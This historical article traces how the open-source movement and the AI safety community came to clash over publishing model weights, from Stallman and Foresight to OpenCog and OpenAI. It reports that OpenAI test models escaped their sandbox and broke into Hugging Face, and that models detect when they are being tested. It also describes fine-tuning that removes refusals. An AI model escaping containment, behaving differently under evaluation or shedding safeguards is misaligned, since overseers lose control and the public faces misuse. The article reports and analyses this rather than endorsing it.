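# How the open-source movement and the AI safety community came into conflict

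## What the two movements want and what releasing a model means

The open-source movement consists of the developers, foundations and companies that promote software anyone may use, study, modify and share. The AI safety community consists of researchers and campaigners mainly concerned with severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Since the late 2010s the two have clashed repeatedly over whether developers of large AI models should publish the models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's help, which is why many safety researchers fear publication and largely why open-source advocates want it.

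### Free software, open source and open knowledge

The movement's oldest branch goes back to Richard Stallman, an American programmer who has campaigned for what he calls free software since 1983. In 1984 he and his collaborators began to write GNU, an operating system that would let people use a computer without proprietary software. "Free" refers here to liberty, and a free program may cost money. In the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, the group defines a free program as one whose users have four freedoms, numbered from zero:

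- Freedom 0: to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and to change it.
- Freedom 2: to pass on copies.
- Freedom 3: to pass on their modified versions.

Freedoms 1 and 3 presuppose access to the source code, the text that programmers write and that a computer translates into a running program.

Stallman's group had ordinary programs in mind, but some details of the definition bear directly on AI. Users may run a program for their own purposes, including ones the developer dislikes, and need not tell the developer what they are doing. The permission must be permanent, so a program is not free if its developer can revoke the licence at will. If a program arbitrarily rejects certain inputs, users may remove the code responsible and distribute the result. A language model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen also rejects an input, though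 not arbitrarily, and a safety researcher would call removing that refusal an attack.

In February 1998 a group of developers met in Palo Alto, California, and chose the name "open source" for much the same practice. According to the Open Source Initiative (2006), which Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded later that month, the participants wanted to win people over on "pragmatic, business-case grounds" and to keep some distance from the philosophy and politics of free software. Stallman argues in *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software* that the two names cover almost the same programs but that the reasons behind them differ. He suggests that an open-source enthusiast shown an excellent proprietary program will ask for a copy, while a free-software activist will refuse it and support a project to replace it. The same difference appears in the argument about AI. Evidence can support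 or refute the claim that openness makes models better or more secure, but it has much less bearing on the claim that people have a right to control their own computing.

Other groups extended the idea from software to texts, images and data. Creative Commons, founded in 2001, released its first copyright licences in December 2002. According to its *History*, the founders modelled them partly on the GNU licence and wrote them for music, film, scholarship and other non-software works. The licences let authors keep some rights and give up others. Open Knowledge, which promotes open data and content, set a stricter standard. Under the draft text in its *Open Definition Development*, knowledge is open if anyone is "free to access, use, modify, and share it", and an open licence must allow use for any purpose. The best-known product of this part of the movement is Wikipedia, whose host, the Wikimedia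 Foundation, exists to spread educational material that anyone may reuse.

### The AI safety community

The safety community is harder to define because it has no equivalent of the four freedoms. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander describes his own side as a "loose band" that includes safety advocates, effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time), rationalists (a largely online community interested in sound reasoning) and activists who want a pause in AI development. Academic computer scientists, AI company staff and researchers at government institutes work on the same problems, and some would reject all of those labels.

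Two fears unite the group. One is misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to, say, break into computers or make a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, in which the system itself acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. A small instance of loss of control occurred in July 2026. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI models being tested internally escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, without direction from any employee.

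The models in that incident were not open, and safety researchers worry about openness mostly because of misuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they find "no substantial evidence" that releasing weights makes it worse. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models and so has a stake in the answer. Alexander, who has no such stake, makes a related argument. Open models trail the best closed ones by about six months, so if developers had the closed models under control, they would have that long to prepare for dangerous open ones. That is a big assumption, and he says himself that nobody yet knows how to align an AI, that is, to make it reliably do what people intend.

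The safety community also has no common position on open models. Alexander thinks most safety organisations have stayed "quietly neutral", and he knows of none that works mainly on opposing open weights. Stephen Casper of MIT, in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, urged safety researchers to accept that such models are coming and to work on making them safer. Anthropic, an AI company whose closed models compete with open ones, denied in a July 2026 statement that it had ever sought a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which a model's openness would depend on how safe its developer can show it to be.

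### Weights, training and access

A language model such as GPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares the numbers to dials, and a modern model has billions or trillions of them. The dials start at random settings. During training, the developer gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, and compares the prediction with the real continuation. An algorithm then turns every dial slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After a great many repetitions, the settings contain grammar, facts and considerable skill, although no programmer wrote any of these down.

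Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a finished model, using a much smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. These refusals are stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who can adjust those numbers can train the refusals away, which explains much of the later conflict.

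Most people use a model without handling its weights. They type into an application, or their software sends requests through an API (a programming interface), and the model runs on the developer's machines. The developer can therefore screen requests, suspend accounts, and change or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. The company had no way to do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

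A company can keep a model entirely to itself, release everything needed to rebuild it, or choose something in between. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish seven options in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that more than thirty countries and international organisations helped to guide. The table follows their scheme and takes its example of a fully open model from the Open Source Initiative.

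| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Call the model from their own software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model through the developer's service | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run and retrain the model | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
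| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Inspect the training as well, under a licence that forbids some uses | BigScience's BLOOM |
| Fully open | Use, study, change and share all of it | Ai2's Olmo |

Journalists and companies often call everything from the fifth row down "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which has published its own definition of open-source AI, objects to this. Katie Steen-James argues in its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) that people who have only the weights can use and share a model but can modify it only in part and cannot fully study it. Researchers working with Olmo had the training data and intermediate versions of the model, so they could insert new information into the data and watch the model memorise or forget it. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) says in the institute's *Open-Weight Models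 Aren't Enough* (2026) that releasing weights alone amounts to "open distribution". HAI reserves the word "open" for models whose developers also publish the code, the tools, and either the training data or an account of it that others can audit.

The two communities therefore care about different distinctions in the table. The Open Source Initiative and Landay care most about whether a model comes with its data and code or only its weights. Safety researchers worry about the step from offering a model through an API to letting people download it, because developers can't undo that step.

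### How weights differ from source code

The GNU Project bases part of its philosophy on software being far easier to copy and change than chairs or sandwiches, and it holds that every user should benefit from this. Weights are just as easy to copy but far more expensive to produce. A volunteer with a laptop can write a useful program, but Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Open-source programmers therefore cannot write their own replacement for a closed model the way Stallman's group did for operating systems, and they depend on a few rich developers to give models away. The largest models are also expensive to run. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory can hold. Tse and colleagues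 infer that misuse of models this large is mainly a danger from well-resourced groups.

Programmers can find a bug by reading source code line by line, but no one can read a model's weights this way. Researchers have to experiment by giving the model inputs and tracing which internal values change, and these methods still give only a partial understanding. This weakens an old argument for open source, that many readers will find the bugs. The argument still partly holds, because outsiders with the weights can run experiments that an API would not allow.

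Whether weights count as source code depends on what someone wants to do with the model. The GNU Project defines source code as the form of a program that people prefer for making changes to it. Weights fit that definition for someone who wants to fine-tune a model, but not for someone who wants to know what it learned from or to train it differently from the beginning.

Retraining can also remove a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and they conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo the safeguards of any model. Filters that a developer supplies alongside the weights are even easier to remove, because the user can switch them off. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data unintentionally weakened a model's refusals.

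Finally, a released model cannot be recalled. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete it, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle for casual abusers, but a determined person can find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. Published source code cannot be recalled either, and free-software advocates insist on this. But users of a program with a security hole want the corrected version because the hole endangers them, whereas people who want to use a model to plan attacks have reason to keep the old copy. Closed weights could also spread beyond recall if they were stolen, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

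### The case for release and the case against it

The first argument for open weights is that outsiders who hold them can check a developer's claims and look for flaws that the developer missed or kept quiet about. Some safety research also depends on direct access to the weights. Tse and colleagues point out that parts of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, require it, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety work on a model close to the frontier.

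Open models also give their users independence, since no supplier can cut them off. A clinic can run an open model on its own computers and keep patients' records there, and speakers of a small language can adapt a model themselves when no large company would do it for them. Stanford HAI reports that an export-control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline, and Landay sees this as a preview of how governments might bargain with access to closed AI.

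A worry about power underlies both points. If a handful of firms control the best models, they decide who may use them, at what price and under whose values. Alexander, who is neutral on the policy, describes the hope behind open weights as people becoming "free yeomen" rather than "corporate serfs". In July, Microsoft (2026) published an open letter, also signed by many other technology companies, making the commercial case that open weights increase competition and keep customers from depending on one provider. Several signatories sell the chips or rent out the computers that open models run on, which gives them a motive to make this argument but does not make it wrong.

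The case against release starts from the fact that a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot withdraw a published one. Developers must therefore decide whether to publish based on tests done beforehand. Bengio and colleagues report that such tests have become less reliable, partly because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A mistake with a closed model may cause harm for some weeks, until the developer notices and intervenes. The developer of an open model may never learn of the harm, and could not stop it anyway.

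Safety researchers worry that people will misuse open models. Some already do. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The larger fear is of attacks that few people can now carry out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named cyberattacks and biological attacks in a reply to the July letter that Willison (2026) quotes. One skilled person could remove a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone else. Safety researchers who argue this way expect capabilities to keep rising until a developer publishes a model whose marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing tools already make possible, is very large. They can expect this without believing that any model now available is that dangerous. In July 2026 Perrigo reported a widespread view that open models were three to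 six months behind the closed models that had broken into Hugging Face.

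## Common roots in the Foresight Institute and OpenCog

Christine Peterson, who was not a programmer, proposed the term "open source software" in 1998 while running the Foresight Institute, a think tank in Los Altos, California, that she and Eric Drexler had founded in 1986. Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, also published in 1986, described nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials atom by atom. Such machines might cure diseases but might also copy themselves out of control. People around Foresight discussed both possibilities, along with artificial intelligence, and became interested in open code because they thought it would make powerful technology more reliable.

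### A new name for free software

In late 1997 Foresight held weekly meetings on computer security. In *How I coined the term 'open source'*, which she wrote in 2006 and published in 2018, Peterson explains that the group considered secure software essential to both nanotechnology and AI, and saw free software as a promising way to get it. But the name confused newcomers, who kept taking "free" to mean the price.

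Eric Raymond, who later co-founded the Open Source Initiative, came to California on 2 February 1998 to help Netscape release its browser's source code. He used Foresight's office as his base and joined a strategy meeting there that night. Peterson came up with the term "open source software" that week. Drexler liked it, but a friend in marketing thought the word "open" was overused. On 5 February, Raymond and others met at the company VA Research. Peterson said little because she expected programmers to give her opinion little weight. Todd Anderson, a Linux programmer who supported the term, worked it into a remark about another subject. A few minutes later another participant used it too, apparently without noticing, and Raymond endorsed it towards the end of the meeting. Terminology takes up only about a tenth of Peterson's notes from that day.

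Peterson was probably not the first to use the phrase "open source". Commenters on her account and on Slashdot's *Ask a Question To Christine Peterson* point to Caldera, a software company that announced an "open source code model" for DOS in 1996. They disagree about whether Caldera's terms were open in the later sense. But the phrase spread after the February meeting, and Netscape and the publisher O'Reilly were using it by the end of the month.

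Foresight now puts the safety motive more strongly than Peterson did. According to Foresight Institute's *1998*, a retelling for its fortieth year, the group concluded that secure software was "inseparable from the long-term safety of both fields". In both accounts the concern was with software faults, which outside readers might find before the faults caused an accident or an intruder discovered them. That is a good reason to publish a nanotechnology factory's control software but not the plans for the factory itself, and Peterson recalls no discussion of whether anyone should publish such plans.

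### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Bill Joy took up the question of dangerous knowledge two years later. Joy was the main author of BSD Unix, which CreativePro's *Notes from the Epicenter* calls one of the first examples of open-source software, so he surely understood what sharing code had achieved. In his *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998.

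Joy feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because they would need no large facilities or rare raw materials, which would put the means of causing a catastrophe "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups". Governments can guard uranium much more easily than a method that anyone can copy. He concluded that humanity should relinquish the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Safety researchers who oppose the release of powerful model weights reason similarly, although most of them would restrict only publication, while Joy would have restricted the research itself.

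One reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, accepts that some partial restraints would help, such as Drexler's recommendation that nanomachines be designed to stop working without some uncommon ingredient. But it argues that careless or malicious developers would ignore any such rule, and concludes that open societies must develop advanced technologies faster. "Open" here describes a political system, so a government could accept the whole argument and still keep every blueprint secret.

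*Open the Future*, from the think tank Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), also argues for publishing. If people everywhere could examine new technologies, millions of them could look for dangerous flaws, as programmers already do with open-source software. The comparison works best where defenders can act on what they find. A software company can release a fix within days, but nobody can fix the human body's vulnerability to a new virus that quickly.

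### The Singularity Institute's first plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known advocates of AI safety, began as an advocate of open-source AI. On 1 January 2000, he announced a plan in the mailing-list message *SITE* to reach the Singularity, the point at which machines become more intelligent than people and transform the world, by 2010. Open-source development would start an AI industry. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence that July with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. At first the founders meant to build a self-improving AI themselves and work out how to make one benevolent.

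They soon dropped the open-source part. A note added to Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) after the founding says that the institute had no current plan to develop open-source software. In July 2001 a list member called Reason asked why the institute had no project on SourceForge, a site that hosted open-source code. Yudkowsky replied that it might open-source some of its tools but that the AI itself did not seem suitable (quoted in Reason, *RE*, 2001). He had changed his mind after learning from Raymond's writing that open source suits some kinds of project better than others. His first objection was therefore about how programmers work, not about danger.

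The Singularity Institute's links with Foresight at this time were through events and announcements. Yudkowsky rushed out a paper on coding a superhuman AI in time for the Foresight Institute's spring 2000 gathering, "Engines of Creation 2000: Confronting Singularity". Foresight's website later carried the Singularity Institute's notice that it could accept tax-deductible donations, with a reminder to attend a session on the Singularity at that weekend's gathering. In 2007 Peterson spoke about "open source physical security" at the Singularity Institute's conference, the Singularity Summit. The two organisations shared an audience, but that does not make the Singularity Institute an offshoot of Foresight. None of its three founders appears in Peterson's account of the meetings that produced the term "open source".

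### OpenCog

The institute went further by helping to fund OpenCog, an open-source framework for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. *The Open Cognition Project*, OpenCog's home page in early 2009, lists the institute as a founding sponsor and major funder. In January 2008 the institute began funding two programmers, Gustavo Gama full-time and Joel Pitt part-time. OpenCog grew out of code from the other founding sponsor, Novamente, a company run by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel led OpenCog and was also the institute's director of research. David Hart, who helped him manage the project, was director of open source projects.

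OpenCog's programmers wrote separate components for different kinds of thinking, such as reasoning about probabilities or learning small programs, and connected them to a shared store of knowledge called the AtomSpace. A volunteer could improve one component without rewriting the others. Outsiders could also look for bugs by reading the code, which they cannot do with the weights of a modern language model.

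Google paid eleven students to work on OpenCog and a sister project in the summer of 2008. Google's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008) describes one student's work on moving the probabilistic reasoning system from a proprietary codebase to the open one. Goertzel wrote the post and, according to a copy on Open Hub, a directory of open-source projects, signed it as the institute's research director.

The Singularity Institute already had doubts when it announced the project. In the safety section of its *February 2008 Update* (2008), an email to supporters, it explained that OpenCog would at first fall far short of AGI, so the serious ethical questions would arise only later. It cited the view of Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, that a broad community can supervise AI development in ways that a small, insular team cannot, but acknowledged "obvious risks" in the open-source approach as the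 system becomes more intelligent. Hibbard was concerned about corruption as well as bugs. He argued that people who design a very powerful AI act on behalf of all humanity, whether or not the law recognises this, and that with so much at stake they will be tempted to serve themselves, so the public needs to see the design.

The institute's support did not last. Goertzel recalls in an October 2010 post on the IEET site that the relationship shrank after Michael Vassar took over the institute's leadership from Tyler Emerson. The institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and Goertzel gave up his title but stayed on as an adviser. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) adds that the institute had come to prefer closed approaches. Neither account says that a quarrel over publishing code ended the funding.

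### The "Scary Idea" and the case for open development

Goertzel wrote the 2010 post because followers of the institute had filled his blog with comments hoping that OpenCog would fail. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the belief behind them, that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without first proving it safe will very probably cause human extinction. He had found no full statement of the argument, so he pieced one together from conversations and online writings:

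1. A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI that started with roughly human values could soon lose its respect for them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very quickly, in what the institute's circle called a hard takeoff, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
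4. A hard takeoff will probably end in an AI that does not respect people's right to exist, unless its designers proved it friendly beforehand.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds fairly plausible but irrelevant, since nobody proposed to build one. He wanted to give an AI goals that looked friendly and then bring it up among people. Human values had changed throughout history, and they seemed robust to him. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but expected it only after a system had clearly matched a very intelligent person, and he expected gradual progress to that level. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe, because a proof needs an exact definition of safety and nobody had one.

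Most of this concerns whether to build AGI at all. It bears on openness because, as Goertzel observed, someone who accepted the Scary Idea should neither build such systems nor publish theories of how to build them. Once a working design is public, any group can decide when to run it, and waiting for a proof of safety protects nobody if a careless group goes ahead without one.

The institute was slow to set out its reasons. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel complained that when he asked for the argument, people told him to study Yudkowsky's blog. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, agreed that the Scary Idea was a common view there and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. Goertzel's complaint was a fair criticism of the institute's confidence, but it didn't show that the Scary Idea was wrong.

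Goertzel wrote in the 2010 post that he was much more worried about "nasty humans taking early-stage AGIs and using them for massive ...". This worry was in tension with his practice of publishing his code.

Goertzel and Pitt faced the difficulty two years later. They called their preference for open development an intuition and did not claim to prove it. They distrusted any self-appointed elite deciding for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They thought a closed project would lose criticism from outside programmers and theorists, and that secrecy might fail anyway because outsiders may seize the project by force, its leaders may be subverted, or a member may defect. Several of their nine proposals also depend on wide participation. They wanted many people to teach an AGI ethics, for instance by meeting it as a character in an online game, and they wanted people closely involved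 when it began to rewrite itself.

They admitted that terrorists might use an open project's code to build something terrible. They answered that terrorists already make little use of the dangerous knowledge in textbooks and on the internet, apparently because people who join such groups can seldom turn published science into working systems. They added that nobody could say how far this protection extends. Their answer is weaker for AI than they acknowledged, because a group that could never have designed a capable AGI might only need to run it, and the AGI could then supply the skill the group lacked.

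Goertzel and Pitt imagined an "AGI Nanny", a system with limited goals that would police the world and hold back more dangerous AI until people understood it better. They pointed out that a team building the Nanny might find itself racing a team in a hurry to reach the Singularity, with each using its own version of the same OpenCog code. Open publication would have given both teams that code. Goertzel and Pitt hoped to lower such risks by starting early, while computers were slow enough for work on ethics to keep up.

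OpenCog never became capable enough to test either side's predictions. Its GitHub page describes many of the old components, including the probabilistic reasoner, as "educational and fun" but unworkable, and their developers no longer maintain them. SingularityNET is building a successor called Hyperon.

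## OpenAI's promise to be open and its retreat

Goertzel's argument with the Singularity Institute concerned a small project, but in December 2015 a much richer group took up his position. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory whose backers had committed $1 billion. The founders shared the safety community's fear of advanced AI. They worried especially that one company, probably Google, would control it, and proposed to prevent this by spreading the technology as widely as possible.

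### The founding promise

Altman suggested the laboratory to Musk in a May 2015 email, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose results would belong to the world through a non-profit. But he did not propose to publish everything. In June he wrote of an ongoing conversation about which work to open-source, and Musk replied "Agree on all". In November Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that might endanger humanity.

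The public heard little of these reservations. In its launch post of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) wrote that it would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work "as papers, blog posts, or code" and would share any patents with the world. Only the patent pledge was a firm commitment. Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, saying that OpenAI's systems would be open source and that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. He expected those systems to surpass human intelligence eventually. People who adapted the work would not have to share their versions, so a company could build a closed product on it.

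Levy asked whether this would help Dr. Evil. Musk said the founders had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that society restrains its bad members because most people are good and can act together, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. This argument works only if people can control their AIs and no AI gets far ahead before the others can respond.

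### Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander attacked both assumptions six days after the launch, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagined a group in the 1920s who feared that one country would monopolise uranium and with it the atomic bomb, so they invented a bomb that anyone could build from the parts of a Model T Ford and sent the instructions to every household. Nobody could then monopolise the weapon, but anyone who assembled it slightly wrong would blow up half the world.

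Alexander thought Levy had asked the wrong question, because if Dr. Evil could control a superintelligent AI, somebody would at least have solved the problem of controlling one. He proposed two other characters. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test a system for as long as it takes, while Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win any fair race because skipping the tests saves years, so Alexander thought the best hope was for the most capable researchers to join Dr. Good and build up a lead. If Dr. Good publishes each advance, that lead disappears and the least careful developer determines how soon the AI is run, because Dr. Amoral can download the unfinished design and run it while Dr. Good is still testing.

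One careless person matters this much only if the mistake can't be corrected afterwards, so Alexander argued that a hard takeoff, the very rapid self-improvement that Goertzel had doubted, was a serious possibility. Evolution took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but people went from spears to nuclear weapons in some tens of thousands. Human brains also have limits that computers lack, such as having to fit through the birth canal. He suggested that once researchers understood the basic principles, they might get from an AI as clever as a cow to one as clever as a person by raising the number of simulated neurons in the code, and to a superintelligence by adding another zero to that number. Tests on the cow-level system would reveal little about the superhuman one, which might also resist correction.

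He accepted that openness would make sense if progress were slow and AIs were easy to control, but he thought its benefits too small to justify the risk. He argued that Microsoft once seemed to have an unbreakable hold on computing before Apple and Google overtook it, and that governments can break up or regulate a company that grows too strong. This is the less convincing half of the essay, because an advanced AI might be able to outthink regulators, which Windows could not. Alexander saw the difficulty, and replied that even a world ruled by Google's co-founder Larry Page would be far better than extinction.

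The safety community was divided over Alexander's argument. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, republished OpenAI's announcement and carried Alexander's essay as a guest post. On the same site, Krakovna (2016) described disagreement among safety researchers in *Clopen AI* and thought that many people were right to fear concentrating the power to create AGI. Bill Hibbard, whose case for public supervision the Singularity Institute had cited in 2008, answered Alexander directly in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. Hibbard (2016) argued that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing, and he wanted public opinion to turn overwhelmingly against large, secret AI projects. His point about computing proved more important than Alexander's essay, though it attracted less attention.

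### Bostrom's analysis

Alexander had taken much of his argument from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* discussed hard takeoffs at length. Bostrom released his own paper on openness, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, as a technical report in 2016 and published it in a journal in 2017. He uses "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas freely, and does not discuss trained weights separately.

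In the short term, Bostrom favours almost any increase in openness because it lets more people use existing techniques at little cost. The effect is small, since the big companies already publish so much. He is less sure about the longer term. Forcing companies to share everything might discourage investment, but sharing also saves researchers from repeating one another's work. He thinks a single laboratory that chooses to be more open will probably speed up progress somewhat, and he expects faster progress to do more good than harm at this stage.

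Bostrom's view changes when he turns to the arrival of superintelligent AI. Developers will then face the control problem of making the AI do what they intend, and society will face the political problem of getting the people with such AIs to use them for the common good. He doubts that a little more openness would much change when superintelligent AI arrives, and worries more about how close the race to build it will be. If every group has the same algorithms, they will differ only in their computers and data, and many groups will be near the front.

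A close race leaves less room for caution. Suppose a developer has finished an AI except for its safety controls, which will take another six months. A developer with a year's lead can finish them and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead must skip them or let a less careful rival overtake it. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. More competitors make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree to wait. An online essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, applied this reasoning to OpenAI itself, which had become a credible rival to Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and was helping others become rivals by sharing its results.

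Bostrom also questions Altman's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. They might do so without protecting people, just as competition among modern humans did not protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. If developers all start from the same public code, their AIs may share the same flaw and fail together. Some technologies may also favour the attacker. If a microbe that could devastate the natural environment were cheap to engineer and very expensive to defend against, the danger would grow with the number of people able to make it.

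Bostrom thinks openness makes it less likely that one small group will control the future, unless the last obstacle to advanced AI is an idea. He illustrates this with a model he calls too simple to be realistic. In the model, an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. Someone who works alone for *y* years has a chance *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) of finding a given idea, and a chance *p*^*k* of finding them all. A team of *n* people has a chance *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*) of finding a given idea, so it is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to find them all.

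The effect can be large. If one person has about a 10 per cent chance of finding each idea, a team of ten has about 63 per cent. The team is then roughly 13,000 times as likely to succeed when each side must find five ideas in secret, but less than seven times as likely when four of the five are already public. Publication therefore helps the lone inventor enormously if AI developers lack ideas. If they lack computers instead, it helps whoever can buy the most of them, usually governments and large companies. Bostrom did not know which they would lack.

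Bostrom concludes that openness about code and science probably raises existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, although he calls his analysis tentative. People who care mainly about those now alive might still reasonably favor openness, since it could bring the benefits of AI sooner and spread them more widely. He welcomes openness about safety methods, and generally about a developer's goals. He also wants outsiders to work on safety, because developers can fool themselves more easily about whether their AI is safe than about whether it works. A laboratory might publish freely at first and stop when advanced AI came near, and Bostrom points out that its early openness would not commit it to sharing later.

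### From sharing research to sharing benefits

OpenAI's founders had by then privately agreed on such a plan. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in the published emails sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour. He summarised the worry that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps an unscrupulous person with overwhelming hardware to build the unsafe kind.

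Sutskever did not dispute this. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Bostrom explains that researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a laboratory that lets them publish can hire better people. Greg Brockman, another founder, had written before the launch that the announcement should appeal above all to the researchers the founders hoped to hire. The need to recruit gave the founders a reason for openness that would weaken once the laboratory was established, though none of this proves that they were insincere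 about spreading power.

OpenAI told the public about the change gradually. In March 2016 a fact-checker at *Wired* asked whether it was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach for now, that OpenAI might later hold back something dangerous, and that it would always give away the benefits. An early, undated page about OpenAI's mission said it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns, but promised not to keep information private "for private benefit".

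The Charter that OpenAI published in 2018 contains no such promise about private benefit. In it, OpenAI committed to providing public goods, which at the time included most of its research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing in future. It would instead share more work on safety, policy and standards. Much of this resembles Bostrom's advice. Like him, OpenAI feared a race in the final stages, and it promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. OpenAI therefore began its retreat privately in January 2016 and made it formal policy in 2018, a year before holding back its language model GPT-2.

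Besides safety, OpenAI came to have a financial reason to publish less. In February 2016 Sutskever still thought that the field lacked key ideas and that large computer clusters were useful but less important. According to OpenAI (2024), its leaders realised in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of computing and billions of dollars a year. Despite the announced $1 billion, the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. The founders discussed setting up a company that could raise money from investors. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted majority ownership and control, the others refused, and he left in February 2018. An OpenAI timeline dates the new company, which capped investors' profits, to March 2019. A business with investors to repay has an obvious motive for keeping its best work from competitors, whatever it thinks about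 safety. Sutskever's email does not show how much of OpenAI's later secrecy came from safety concerns and how much from this motive, because he wrote it before the need for so much money was clear.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in February 2024. He alleged that OpenAI's closeness to Microsoft had undermined its original mission of creating open-source technology (Metz, 2024) and that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). Within a week, OpenAI published Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, "Yup," to show that Musk had understood that the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI.

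The emails damaged Musk's version of events because they show that he knew of the plan to become less open and raised no objection. But he had agreed to it in reply to an argument about safety, and what he accused OpenAI of was closer to keeping its science secret to make money, which he had not agreed to. Both sides also had commercial interests in the case, since Musk had founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023.

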